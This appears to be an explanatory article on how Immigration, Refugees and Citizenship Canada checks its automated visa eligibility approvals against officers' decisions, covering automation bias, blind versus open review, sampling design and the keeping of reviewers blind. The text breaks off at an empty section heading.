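# Monitoring agreement between officers and automated eligibility assessments as a check on automation bias

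## How automated eligibility approval works and why agencies check it against officers

In an automated positive eligibility assessment, software finds that an applicant meets a programme's requirements without an officer examining that question. Some government agencies rely on these assessments for routine applications, while an officer keeps the final decision. To check the software, the agency has officers decide a sample of the same files and calculates the share on which officer and software agree, called the concordance rate (or, at some agencies, the concurrence rate). Agencies cite a high rate as evidence that the software works, and sometimes also as reassurance that officers are not simply going along with it.

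The main documented case is Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal department that decides applications for visas, permits and permanent residence. IRCC assesses both eligibility and admissibility. Applicants are eligible if they meet the programme's requirements. For example, someone applying to visit must satisfy an officer that they will leave by the end of their authorised stay. Applicants are admissible if they are not barred on grounds such as security, crime or health. Nearly all of IRCC's automated approval concerns eligibility.

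### One application, from intake to decision

IRCC began with the visitor visa, officially the temporary resident visa, and in 2018 introduced a system for online applications from China and India. McEvenue and Mann (2021), in *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, give the reasons for that choice; he was a policy director at IRCC and she a government lawyer. Volumes were growing fast, the data were well structured, many cases were simple, and a refused visitor usually loses less than a refused immigrant. (Usually. Someone who wants to see a dying relative might disagree.)

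Most of what outsiders know about the workflow comes from that paper and from Nalbandian's (2021) *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*. Nalbandian approached 198 employees of IRCC and the refugee board and interviewed roughly one in ten. When someone in China applies online to visit a relative in Toronto, the file first passes through "officer rules", conditions that experienced visa officers wrote. These pick out files with signs of a criminal record or a security concern, and files that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. If the file triggers a rule, it skips the model and an officer decides it in the ordinary way.

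If the application triggers none of these, the model sorts it into one of three tiers. Tier 1 holds the simplest cases, such as a returning applicant with a good travel history. The system records these applicants as eligible without an officer reviewing their eligibility. An officer then screens them for admissibility and grants or refuses the visa. Tier 2 (medium complexity) and Tier 3 (high complexity) applications go to officers, who decide both eligibility and admissibility themselves.

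The model's rules came from officers' past decisions. IRCC's data scientists started with China. They trained the first model on more than 180,000 visitor-visa applications that the Beijing office had decided between January 2015 and December 2017, looking for the factors that led to near-unanimous approval. A senior officer reviewed the resulting rules. According to Nalbandian, a Director General then approved the officer rules and became the decision-maker of record, accountable for every eligibility approval the system issues. Her interviewees also said that IRCC had tried "black box" models, found that they performed only slightly better, and chose instead a model whose logic people can read.

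When McEvenue and Mann wrote their paper in 2019, the model had sorted over 160,000 applications and approved eligibility in more than 55,000 of them, about a third. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that the eligibility assessment of simple files is 87% faster with the system.

Part of that speed comes from officers not reassessing eligibility. Nalbandian reports that IRCC instructs them not to revisit it on a Tier 1 file unless new information turns up while they are checking admissibility or verifying the passport. An officer who otherwise lets the finding stand unexamined is therefore following instructions. Officers can still intervene. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a public explanation of a sister tool, confirms that the officer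 can overturn that tool's eligibility finding during the admissibility review.

Nalbandian thinks this encourages complacency, especially if officers hear how rarely their colleagues disagree with the model. Her worry is reasonable, but she offers no data on how officers behave. The instruction also means that officers almost never examine eligibility on Tier 1 files outside the sample check, and this is easier to establish.

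### Approval without refusal

None of IRCC's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it. The department has kept this rule from the start and restated it in *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister to use in Parliament. An eligibility tool can only approve a file or pass it to an officer, and passing it on doesn't mean the application should be refused. For visitor records, which let visitors already in Canada stay longer, IRCC expects officers to approve most of the files the tool passes to them.

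That restriction limits the damage from mistakes but does not prevent them. The software can approve an applicant whom a careful officer would have found ineligible. It can also fail to recognise a simple file, which then waits for an officer. According to Immigration News Canada's *Canada’s New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025), a mistake by the newest tool would probably mean a delay for a routine applicant. That leaves out wrong approvals, which are the errors a comparison with officers can catch, because IRCC draws the sample from files the software has approved.

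Canada's Auditor General found that spousal applications outside the automated stream were unduly facing longer processing times. IRCC responded that it would report on the difference and consider whether further action was needed. The tool can therefore leave applicants worse off without refusing anyone, and no concordance rate would show this.

### Which programmes use such tools

Staff at IRCC write the rules for its tools from their knowledge of the programme, or machine learning extracts them from past files by finding combinations of characteristics that officers nearly always approved. The department calls the machine-learning route "advanced analytics". Both kinds are if-then rules that people review before use, and the software does not adopt new rules on its own. That last point may be how the department can maintain in its 2026 briefing note that it does not use "intelligent automation",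 although it classed its first spousal tool as using artificial intelligence in *Q-1772* (2023), a written answer to Parliament.

The table below follows the department's public list, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, with the study permit tool added from other sources.

| Programme | What the software can approve | Where the rules come from |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas, applications from abroad | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
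| Visitor records | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Spouses and partners applying in Canada | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and machine learning |
| Spouses and partners applying from abroad | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and machine learning |
| Study permit extensions | Eligibility | Decision tree with training data from 2024 on |
| Work permit extensions and post-graduation work permits | Eligibility | Officers only |
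| International Experience Canada work permits | Eligibility | Officers only |
| Privately sponsored refugees | The sponsor's part of the file | Officers only |
| Canada-Ukraine emergency travel (temporary measure) | Some applications in full | Officers only |
| Electronic travel authorisations | Some applications in full | Officers only |

The last two rows are exceptions because the software can also determine admissibility and give final approval. In January 2022, after Nalbandian described the visitor-visa system, IRCC updated its China and India models and added a third model covering all other countries.

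The study permit extension model is the most recent eligibility tool. On 12 November 2025, IRCC (2025) released its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal bodies complete for systems that make or recommend decisions about people. It modified the record on 31 March 2026. Immigration News Canada, which quotes the assessment at length, describes the model as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends either in "eligible" or in a transfer to an officer. IRCC left out training data from before 2024 because the rules for international students changed in December 2023 and January 2024, and a model trained on older files would have learned requirements that no longer applied. The use of training data indicates that the tool is machine-learned, but the same account also mentions "predefined business rules", so staff probably wrote part of it.

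IRCC announced no new eligibility tool in its February 2026 briefing note. Its recent launches are a chatbot for staff (early 2026) and GeoMatch (late 2025), a voluntary pilot that suggests where in Canada newcomers might settle. Neither makes decisions on applications.

Agreement with officers can mean different things depending on whether a tool learned its rules or staff wrote them. The visitor-visa models learned from officers' past decisions, so an officer who agrees with one is largely agreeing with earlier officers. The original China model, for example, learned from the Beijing office's decisions from 2015 to 2017. If that office had a blind spot, the model may well have inherited it, and the officers who checked the model's approvals may have shared it. Staff derived the work permit tools' rules from the programme's criteria, so agreement with those tools is closer to a test of whether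 the rules capture how officers apply the criteria in practice.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. Suppose the tool marks a visitor eligible although the bank statement in the file is forged, and the officer notices something odd about the statement but lets the finding stand. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. An officer screening an approved file for admissibility might assume the whole file has no problems and overlook a discrepancy in the travel history that no rule covered.

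The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion: people discount an algorithm's output even where it is more reliable than their own judgement, often after seeing it make a mistake. An officer with this aversion would repeatedly reopen eligibility on Tier 1 files and overturn sound findings. The agency would lose the time it hoped to save, and the officer would refuse applicants whom a less suspicious officer would not.

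Officers may also treat the lack of an automatic approval as a warning, even though a file in Tier 2 or Tier 3 carries no negative finding. IRCC teaches them that it does not mean they should refuse. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that once a file carries a high-risk flag, officers start looking for reasons to refuse it. She points to internal figures that suggest they spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. Her evidence is indirect, and she says she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. The concordance check cannot show whether officers react this way, because it does not sample files that the software did not approve.

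### What the department says the check is for

IRCC's descriptions of the check have varied slightly in wording over the years, but they all concern the quality of the software. In its 2022 committee briefing, the department said it sends a percentage of automatically approved visitor-visa files for full human review to ensure that the system is "fair and functioning as intended". McEvenue and Mann had earlier taken officers' 99.5% agreement in a daily 10% sample as a sign that the model was consistent with human decision-making, and low rates of adverse outcomes among approved visitors as further confirmation of its accuracy.

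*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which IRCC released in September 2023 for its two work permit tools, names automation bias as a risk and lists the department's precautions against it. IRCC trains officers not to let the triage results influence their decisions, and its user manual explains that the bins are administrative groupings with no bearing on a client's risk. These precautions are necessary because officers see a spreadsheet of how the tool sorted each application, which IRCC says is laid out in a neutral way. IRCC also has a quality assurance process that monitors "whether officers make the same positive eligibility determinations as the tools", which it says "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools".

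On a strict reading, training and the manual deal with the officers, while the check deals with the tools and any discrimination hidden in their rules. But "biases introduced by the tools" could just as well mean a habit of deference that the tools create in officers, and a reader will easily take it that way after a paragraph on automation bias. The check is therefore meant to show that the tools introduce no bias of their own and also, though IRCC implies this more than it asserts it, to guard against over-reliance, where an officer accepts a wrong output that the same officer would have rejected without the tool.

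The study permit assessment draws a somewhat clearer line between comparing the system's decisions with human ones and preventing automation bias, at least in the passages that Immigration News Canada quotes. The comparison is meant to "safeguard against unintentional or unfair outcomes". IRCC tries to prevent automation bias by withholding the system's rules and any information about its analysis from officers. This seems a weak defence, because an officer who receives a file only for admissibility screening can work out that the software has already approved eligibility, even without knowing why.

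IRCC's standard for its officers is more demanding than any of these measures. *Responsible Use of AI in Immigration Decision-Making* (McEvenue and Mann, 2021), presented to a government data conference, includes the guiding principle "Officers should be informed, not led to conclusions." Testing whether a tool leads officers to conclusions requires observing officers who know what the tool found, and the officers in the visitor-visa sample do not know this.

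## Deciding what the comparison is meant to test

An agency that compares officers with its software usually reports one agreement rate. People then use that rate to answer three different questions:

- Would officers have approved the same files on their own? Blind review answers this, because the officer decides without knowing what the software found.
- How often do officers change the software's finding? Open review answers this, because the officer knows the finding and can overturn it. The share that officers overturn is the override rate.
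- Does knowing the finding change what officers decide? To answer this, the agency has to run both kinds of review on similar files and compare the results.

A comparison can reveal over-reliance only if officers see the model's assessment before deciding. IRCC's daily visitor-visa check is a blind review, so they don't see it. Nalbandian gives the department's target as 99% agreement and says the model met it from launch until at least February 2020. This gives IRCC a reasonable answer to whether officers would have approved the same files, but the check doesn't show whether officers defer to the model.

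### Why a blind sample cannot detect deference

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, treats the decision of a person working alone as a function of the case data, X, and the person's own expertise, Z. When the person oversees a machine, the decision also depends on the machine's output, Y_M. Automation bias is an effect of Y_M on the decision, so it cannot occur in blind review, where the officer never sees Y_M.

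Every officer in an office might accept the software's findings without opening the file. In a blind sample, those officers would have to decide for themselves, so they would agree with the software as often as equally skilled officers in another office who distrust it and check everything.

Agreement in open review depends on both the officers' deference and the quality of the software. If officers overturn almost nothing, the software may be very good, or the officers may have stopped checking its assessments.

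### Two systems with the same override rate

Suppose System A is wrong on 1% of its approvals. Officers would catch 80% of those errors working alone, but only 40% after seeing the approval. System B is wrong on 0.5% of its approvals, and officers would catch 80% of those errors whether or not they saw the approval. The table shows the results if officers reviewed 100,000 approvals from each system. It also includes System C, which makes as many errors as A but whose officers don't defer to it.

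| | Wrong approvals | Rejected in blind review | Rejected in open review | Wrong approvals left after open review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 | 800 (0.8%) | 400 (0.4%) | 600 |
| System B | 500 | 400 (0.4%) | 400 (0.4%) | 100 |
| System C | 1,000 | 800 (0.8%) | 800 (0.8%) | 200 |

In open review, A and B both have 99.6% agreement, yet A leaves six times as many wrong approvals in place. The blind sample distinguishes A from B but not from C, which differs from A only in deference. An agency therefore needs both kinds of review to distinguish A from both B and C.

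### The general formula

Let *e* be the share of the system's approvals that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that officers catch when they work alone, and *d* the share of those catches that they lose when they see the approval. Then:

- blind disagreement = *e* × *c*
- open disagreement = *e* × *c* × (1 − *d*)
- *d* = 1 − (open disagreement ÷ blind disagreement)

The agency can use the last line to work out *d* without knowing how often the system is wrong or how good its officers are. For System A, *d* is 1 − 0.4/0.8, or one half.

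With blind review alone, the agency learns only the product of *e*, the share of the model's approvals that are wrong, and *c*, the share of those errors that officers catch. McEvenue and Mann reported 99.5% agreement, so *e* × *c* was 0.5%. If officers caught 80% of the errors, the model was wrong on about 0.6% of its approvals. If they caught only 25%, it was wrong on 2%. The model had approved about 55,000 applicants by then, so a 2% error rate would mean 1,100 wrong approvals, of which officers reviewing blind would have noticed 275.

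The blind disagreement rate sets an upper limit on one kind of over-reliance. Officers can over-rely only on wrong approvals that they would have rejected on their own, and those are all among the blind disagreements. So if the 0.5% rate is accurate, even officers who never questioned an approval would wrongly accept at most 0.5% of the approved files because of the system. This is a better argument for the blind check than the one IRCC makes, but it covers only eligibility decisions on files the software approved.

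All of this assumes that officers never reject a correct approval. They surely do sometimes, and seeing the system's finding may prevent some of these mistakes. If officers using System B also reject 0.5% of correct approvals when working alone, but only 0.1% once they see the finding, blind disagreement rises to about 0.9% and open disagreement to about 0.5%. The formula then gives a *d* of 44%, although the officers catch as many real errors as before. An analyst would read this as deference, when seeing the finding has in fact prevented mistakes. To distinguish deference from prevented mistakes, the agency needs a reference decision on each disputed file, such as one from a senior panel.

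The formula also assumes that the two groups of files are alike, that equally skilled officers take equal care over them, and that working with the software has not changed how officers decide when they can't see its output. The last assumption may not hold for long. An officer who has screened thousands of automatic approvals may come to regard returning travellers as safe, and would then approve them in a blind sample too. Both disagreement rates would fall, and the reason would not be clear from the rates alone.

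### Errors that officers and the software share

Officers may have a low catch rate because they miss the same things the software misses, not because they are careless. There is reason to expect this at IRCC, which built its first visitor-visa model from the factors behind Beijing officers' near-unanimous approvals. Later officers could therefore be expected to agree with the model at a high rate. IRCC similarly describes the visitor-record files that its tool approves as cases an officer "would be very likely" to approve.

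Accounts differ on what the training data contained. Nalbandian writes that IRCC selected approved applications, while McEvenue and Mann describe applications with final decisions, which would include refusals. The second account fits better with the National Research Council's review of the model's method. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of the visitor-visa system's public documents and applicants' discussions on Reddit, reports that the review treats refusals as a relatively small class in the data and covers under-sampling, which means training on fewer of the common cases so that the rare ones carry more weight. IRCC would have had no reason to under-sample if it had trained the model on approvals alone.

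In an invented example, Beijing officers in 2015 routinely accepted a type of employment letter that a local agent was forging. Applicants with the letter would have had a near-perfect approval record, so the model would have learned to approve them. A blind officer with the same training and trust in the letter would approve them too, so *c* in the formula is close to zero for errors of this kind. Suppose a system is wrong on 3% of its approvals, and 2.5 percentage points of that are errors officers would also make. If officers caught 80% of the rest, blind disagreement would be 0.4%, the same as for System B, which is wrong on 0.5% of its approvals.

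A mistaken approval can also become evidence for a later one. In its 2022 committee briefing, IRCC cites applications from certain clients it had approved to visit in the past ten years as an example of non-complex applications. If the earlier approval was wrong, the model may count it in the applicant's favour, and a human reviewer may well do the same.

High blind agreement is still useful because it indicates that the pattern from the training years continues to hold on new files. Blind disagreement should rise if a programmer miscoded a rule, or if officers recognised a new kind of fraud that the model missed. Das and colleagues report that the National Research Council endorsed retraining the models every three months, and the blind sample matters for that as well. If IRCC retrained a model on automatic approvals without separating them from officers' own decisions, it would be training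 the model on its own output.

To find shared errors, an agency needs evidence that doesn't come from officers' opinions. IRCC has some. McEvenue and Mann say that the department feeds data on approved visitors who break the terms of their stay back into the system, "to the extent possible", but they give no figures. These data also can't show which refusals were wrong, because refused applicants never get the chance to visit Canada and go home on time.

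### Can the check "ensure" that the tools introduce no bias?

IRCC makes this claim about its two work permit tools. Staff wrote the rules, so the tools did not inherit bias from a set of past decisions the way the visitor-visa models could have, but the claim is still too strong.

A tool that can only approve applications treats groups unequally mainly through which applicants it leaves for officers to decide. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally eligible, and the tool approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other. If officers agreed with every approval, the concordance rate would be 100%, yet 70% of the second group would face the longer wait for an officer, compared with 40% of the first. IRCC's comparison covers the tool's approvals, so it leaves out the files that would reveal this difference.

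The check also takes officers' decisions as the standard, and officers may be biased themselves. New Canadian Media reports that in 2022 a parliamentary committee examined why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27% among French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. That finding concerns a different programme and doesn't show bias in work permit decisions, but it is a reason for IRCC not to assume that a tool is fair because it agrees with officers. According to the same article, no comparable independent review has examined whether the automated triage produces uneven outcomes.

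It is also unclear whether the work permit check is blind. If the officers doing the check have the spreadsheet of triage results that processing officers receive, their agreement may partly reflect the tool's influence on them.

A narrower version of the claim is defensible. If the reviews are blind and officers agree with nearly all the approvals, the tools are probably not approving many people whom officers would have turned down. The phrase "introduced by the tools" could be read that narrowly. But an ordinary reader would take the sentence to cover discrimination in general, and to support that broader claim the agency has to compare how the tools treat different groups.

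McEvenue and Mann recommend a similar check, ongoing analysis of a model's outputs for discriminatory effects. They also discuss *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), in which the Supreme Court faulted the federal prison service for relying on risk assessments without checking that they were valid for Indigenous offenders. Agreement from prison staff would not have shown that the assessments were valid for this group. IRCC separately tests the visitor-visa system for bias and conducts gender-based analysis of it, but Das and colleagues note that many of the supporting documents are not public.

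### Where officers can still defer to the software

IRCC instructs officers not to reopen eligibility on approved visitor-visa files without new information, which largely removes their choice. The system's impact assessment, as Das and colleagues summarize it, is more permissive and lets officers revisit eligibility if they encounter information that affects it. For work permits, IRCC says that officers review all relevant information and never let the tool's output replace their own assessment. An agency needs to know which of these expectations its officers follow before it can interpret their override rate.

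Suppose the agency tells officers to recheck eligibility on only one approved file in twenty. System C's officers don't defer at all, but they would now override 0.04% of approvals instead of 0.8%. Comparing that with the blind rate would wrongly suggest that deference made them miss 95% of the errors they would have caught, when they were only following instructions. Everyday overrides on such files therefore can't serve as the open half of the comparison. For that half, the agency needs to ask officers to examine eligibility even though they know the software's finding.

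The blind disagreement rate roughly estimates how often a full review would have changed the findings that officers leave alone under this instruction. Officers' own deference can have more influence on other decisions, starting with what they count as new information. For example, an officer who notices an odd bank balance while screening for admissibility has to decide whether it is worth reopening a question that the software has apparently settled.

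The admissibility check is the larger concern. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* summarises how data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, assessed a tool that approves eligibility for working-holiday and similar permits. They had no significant concerns about deploying it, but warned that officers who know eligibility was approved automatically may be less strict when they assess admissibility and make the final decision.

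This is plausible, because the same document can matter to both questions. A forged bank statement undermines a visitor's claim that they can pay for the trip, and it may also make them inadmissible for misrepresentation. The work permit tools include known admissibility concerns in their triage criteria, so an officer has some reason to think that an approved file raises no admissibility concerns either. The officer can safely infer this only about concerns already on record, not about anything the software couldn't see.

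IRCC replied that staff would fully assess a random sample of applications twice a week, and described this as one of its safeguards against officers becoming overly reliant on the system. It did not say whether those staff would know the tool's finding. They may defer to the finding if they know it, but without it their assessments can't show what happens when officers do know. Regular full assessments might keep officers in practice, but IRCC would still need another way to find out whether this had worked.

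The department also leaves the tool's rules out of the user manual to reduce automation bias. McEvenue and Mann, by contrast, had recommended a clear explanation of how a tool works, what it reviews and why it flags parts of a file. Officers who know the rules might start applying them in place of their own judgement, but officers who don't know them can't tell what the software left unchecked, which seems the worse problem for the admissibility screen.

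A concordance rate can't capture any of this, since these tools make no admissibility finding for an officer to agree with. The visitor-visa sample could still help. Nalbandian says that officers in the blind check decide admissibility as well as eligibility, and the 10% of Tier 1 files they review are randomly selected. IRCC could therefore compare how often these officers find applicants inadmissible with how often their colleagues do on the other 90%. A lower rate among the colleagues would be a warning sign of deference but not proof, because the blind officers also read more of the file.

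Deference can also work against applicants whom the software did not approve. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* suggests that an officer who knows a file's tier might be "implicitly swayed". Bellissimo Law Group confirms, in a brief to Parliament, that deciding officers have no access to the triage rules. But when an officer has to decide eligibility on a file in a programme with automatic approvals, one likely explanation is that the software didn't approve it. (The blind sample puts some approved files into the same queue, which makes the signal a little weaker.)

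In its reply to the peer review, IRCC acknowledges the potential risk that officers could refuse unapproved applications at a higher rate once the tool is in use. But a higher refusal rate in that group would not by itself show that officers had become harsher. Suppose officers would refuse 200 of every 1,000 applicants, and the tool approves 330 of the easiest among the other 800. The officers now decide 670 files and refuse the same 200 people. Their refusal rate rises from 20% to about 30%, though none of their decisions has changed. To find out whether the missing approval itself makes officers harsher, IRCC would have to compare how they decide similar files when they know the tool did not approve them and when they don't know.

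## Choosing the files and keeping reviewers blind

For a blind review, an agency has to choose files without regard to how they might turn out and then get them to officers with no trace of the software's finding. It can do this in five steps:

1. Define the population. For a check on approvals, this is every eligibility approval the software issues in a given period, taken from the software's own log. A list of finished cases is a poor substitute, because it leaves out applicants who withdrew and files still in security screening.
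2. Have a computer draw the sample at random as soon as the software issues an approval, before any officer opens the file.
3. Hold back the approval and send the file to an officer through the same queue, and with the same paperwork, as files the software did not approve.
4. Have the officer record a finding, with reasons, in a form that nobody can edit afterwards.
5. Reveal the software's finding and compare the two.

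Picking files too late or showing officers the software's finding too early can spoil the comparison. If a supervisor picks files after officers have started on them, the sample will lean towards files that someone found suspicious, or perhaps towards the quick ones. If officers see the software's finding before committing to their own, some who would have disagreed will agree instead, and the agreement rate will rise.

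The agency should sample households rather than individuals, because family members who apply together usually get the same decision. Sampling individuals may count one judgement four times for a family of four.

### The visitor-visa pilot

IRCC's visitor-visa pilot, which included a daily blind check, seems to have followed most of these steps. Both published results are old. McEvenue and Mann reported 99.5% agreement in 2019, and Nalbandian reported that the model met its 99% target up to 19 February 2020.

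Nalbandian says that IRCC draws the 10% sample from Tier 1 approvals, while McEvenue and Mann write of "the cases processed by the automated system", which could include Tier 2 and Tier 3 files. Nalbandian is probably right, because the model makes no eligibility finding on Tier 2 and Tier 3 files, so officers would have nothing to agree with. McEvenue and Mann also don't mention blinding. Nalbandian does, and *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis that draws on access-to-information files, cites the system's impact assessment as confirming that officers don't know the triage result.

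None of these accounts gives the number of files reviewed. If IRCC sampled 10% throughout, officers had reviewed about 5,500 of the 55,000 approvals by the time McEvenue and Mann wrote, and had disagreed with fewer than 30. Meurrens on Immigration dates the first triage rules to April 2018, so the sample would have averaged about ten files a day. On a day with ten files, a single disagreement lowers the agreement rate to 90%. IRCC therefore needs weeks or months of results to judge whether agreement meets a 99% target, and even then has to allow for chance.

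The access-to-information files contain another 99% figure. Tao reports that IRCC has an "overall confidence threshold (approval rate) of 99%" for Tier 1 cases, and Meurrens on Immigration explains a rule's confidence threshold as how reliably and consistently it leads to one outcome. So IRCC apparently chose rules that selected applicants officers had approved about 99% of the time, then expected officers in the daily check to approve 99% of the applicants those rules selected. If officers kept deciding as their colleagues had in the training years, the model would meet the target more or less automatically. The check is still worth running, because rules extracted from old files often do worse on new ones. But the target seems to reflect past practice rather than a judgement about how many wrong approvals IRCC can accept.

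Tao also says that the sampled files go into Tier 2 manual review. He points out that officers who are asked to assess eligibility can infer that the file should be in Tier 2 or Tier 3. In the pilot, that guess would nearly always have been right. About 105,000 of the 160,000 applications that the model sorted went to officers without an approval. The sample added about 5,500 that the model had approved, which made up about one in twenty of the files awaiting a full review.

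Officers in the sample may therefore have believed that the model had *not* approved the applicant, instead of having no belief about its decision. If that belief made them stricter, they would have disagreed with the model more often, and the 99.5% would slightly understate how often they would have agreed with it if they had never thought about its decision.

### What IRCC has not published

IRCC has not published how many files it sampled, how many disagreements it found or what reasons officers gave. It also has not published a breakdown by rule, country or visa office. Fewer than 30 disagreements could be scattered oversights or could all come from one bad rule, and the department would respond very differently in each case.

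Later figures are hard to find. IRCC's 2022 committee briefing no longer gave a number for the sample and referred only to "a certain percentage" of approved applications. Neither its February 2026 briefing note nor Tao's description of the check includes an agreement rate. IRCC's web page *Using technology responsibly* gives only a general assurance that staff often review and assess all the models. On another page, IRCC says it reviews the tools to make sure their results are consistent with "applications that receive a full human review". This could mean comparing two findings on the same file or comparing one group of files with another, which is a much weaker check.

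The published rates also predate the January 2022 changes to the models, so neither the 99.5% nor the 99% measures how the current models perform.

Outside reviewers have not filled the gap. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for the visitor-visa system, the National Research Council's peer review dates from 2018, before the federal directive on automated decisions, and does not cover everything in that directive. The Council reviewed the method before launch, so it had no results from the daily sample to examine. In testimony on openparliament.ca (2023), federal auditors told MPs that IRCC had met the quality management requirements for the automated tool they examined. This is some reassurance that IRCC has a process, but the answer contains no agreement figures.

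The department could probably release more without exposing its triage rules. Meurrens on Immigration has already published approval rates for each visitor-visa tier up to 28 January 2020. Those rates don't measure agreement, but monthly counts of sampled files and disagreements would be no more sensitive.

### The sample for working-holiday permits

For the International Experience Canada model, peer reviewers at Global Affairs Canada instead worked from documents that IRCC gave them, including a proposed quality assurance plan. Besides warning about lenient admissibility checks, they asked IRCC to describe the plan more clearly and to name the team responsible for auditing the model.

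The reviewers had already seen a plan, so it isn't clear whether IRCC added the twice-weekly random sample described in its reply because of their warning or had included it from the start. IRCC also planned weekly statistics, which it could make less frequent after three months if the results met expectations.

The published summary does not give the sample size or mention blind review. It also describes a sample of "applications", whereas the visitor-visa check samples approvals. If IRCC draws from all applications, the sample can also include routine files that the model should have approved, and staff can't assume that a given file has an approval. If it draws only from approvals, staff who know they are doing quality assurance know the finding before they open the file.

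Before the model's launch on 7 November 2023, IRCC had a small group of processing staff test it by working with its output and practising the quality checks. This is a sensible way to find problems, but these staff would be a poor choice to review a blind sample later because they have learned what an approved file looks like.

### How officers find out

The case record is the most obvious place where a reviewing officer could see the automated result. With its two other work permit tools, IRCC sends each automatic approval straight to the Global Case Management System, the database officers work in. Unless the agency withholds that entry for sampled files, an officer who opens one will see that the applicant has already passed on eligibility. Withholding the entry can also reveal which files were sampled, because officers will eventually notice if those files have an empty field where ordinary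 files have a note explaining why they need an officer.

The spreadsheet of triage results that officers receive from those tools also reveals the automated assessment, however neutral its wording. Officers who use it every day will learn which label goes with files that arrive already approved. According to Meurrens on Immigration, IRCC put the simple cases in a "Green Bin" in a 2021 pilot for spousal applications, a name officers would have understood immediately.

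A separate queue for quality checks is worse, because if the agency samples only approvals, officers can infer that the software approved every file in the queue. Regular batches have a similar effect. If about ten extra files turn up each morning, officers will guess where they came from.

The application itself may reveal that a file is part of the daily check, and this is the hardest clue to remove. Tao found that the China model has five rules for identifying Tier 1 files and 159 for Tiers 2 and 3. Approved applicants therefore fit a few profiles, probably including visitors with an earlier approval. An officer asked to do a full eligibility review of such a person may wonder why the model didn't approve the file, and could easily guess that it came from the daily check. This is a reason to leave the triage rules out of the user manual, whatever the drawbacks for the admissibility screen.

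Leaks can raise or lower the agreement rate, so an agency can't correct for them by subtracting a little from it. Some officers who realise that the software approved a file will agree with it. Others will realise that management is checking, read the file more carefully than usual and find more problems.

It also helps if an auditor can reconstruct what the reviewer saw, and IRCC's record-keeping makes that difficult. Many officers process temporary residence applications in Chinook, a tool that displays files in an Excel spreadsheet. Tao reports that these spreadsheets aren't kept past the end of the day, and Meurrens on Immigration reports that IRCC deleted the spousal pilot's triage reports after use. The agency should save a copy of everything on the officer's screen, at least for sampled files.

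### Asking officers to guess

An easy way to test for leaks is to ask officers what they think the software decided, after they record their own finding and before the agency reveals the software's. The agency has to include some files the software did not approve. Otherwise, an officer who always answers "approved" will be right every time, even without a leak.

The agency then calculates how often officers guess "approved" on files the software approved, and subtracts how often they guess it on files the software did not approve. The gap will be about zero if officers know nothing about the software's findings, and 100 percentage points if they know every finding.

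Some gap is unavoidable, because approved files tend to be easier and officers can see that from the documents. To find out how much comes from the documents alone, the agency can give comparable officers clean copies of similar files, with only the application and its supporting evidence. The results might look like this:

| | Guessed "approved" on approved files | Guessed "approved" on other files | Gap |
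|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copies | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Live system | 85% | 25% | 60 points |

In this invented example, 30 points of the gap come from the applications and the other 30 from something in the live system, such as a label or a queue. The agency can ask officers what they based their guesses on and fix whatever they mention. It can do little about the part that comes from the applications except mix in easy files that the software did not approve, if there are any.

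Comparing the agreement rate for officers who guessed right with the rate for officers who guessed wrong would be misleading. An officer who has just found an applicant ineligible will tend to guess that the software didn't approve the file either, so wrong guesses would be more common among the disagreements even if nothing had leaked.

Asking officers before the decision would avoid this, but it would make them think about the software when they should be reading the file. One compromise is to ask beforehand on a small, separate set of files and leave those files out of the agreement rate.

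### Random or stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every approval has the same chance of selection, so the agreement rate in the sample directly estimates the rate for all approvals. But the sample will contain few files of rare types. In a stratified sample, the agency first divides the approvals into groups and then draws at random within each. It can take a disproportionately large share from the groups that concern it.

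A decision tree like IRCC's provides one ready-made way to group approved files, because each file is approved by exactly one rule. Suppose Rule A produces 90% of approvals and officers reject 0.3% of them, while Rule B produces the other 10% and officers reject 3% of those. The agency has capacity to review 1,000 files.

| | Files from A | Files from B | Expected disagreements, A | Expected disagreements, B |
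|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 900 | 100 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Stratified, half from each rule | 500 | 500 | 1.5 | 15 |

With the random sample, the agency would report about 99.4% agreement and might overlook the three disagreements under Rule B. It would probably notice the fifteen in the stratified sample. But the raw agreement rate in that sample is only about 98.4%, because so many of the files come from the worse rule. To estimate the rate for all approvals, the agency multiplies each rule's agreement rate by that rule's share of approvals and adds the results: 0.9 × 99.7% + 0.1 × 97% = 99.43%. If it forgets this step, its software will look worse than it is, and the rate will jump whenever the agency changes the mix of files.

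It can also make sense to group files by something other than rule. For a few weeks after changing a rule, an agency might review every approval made under the new version. It might also want enough files from each country to notice if officers reject approvals from one country more often than from others. But if it samples many more files of one easily recognised type, officers may start to recognise which files are in the sample.

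The simplest arrangement is probably to keep a continuous random sample, so that the overall rate stays comparable from month to month, and to add files from groups that need attention. IRCC had the capacity to do this in the visitor-visa pilot. Its sample of ten percent of all approvals was generous, and some of that effort might have been better directed at the rarer rules.

### Before or after the decision

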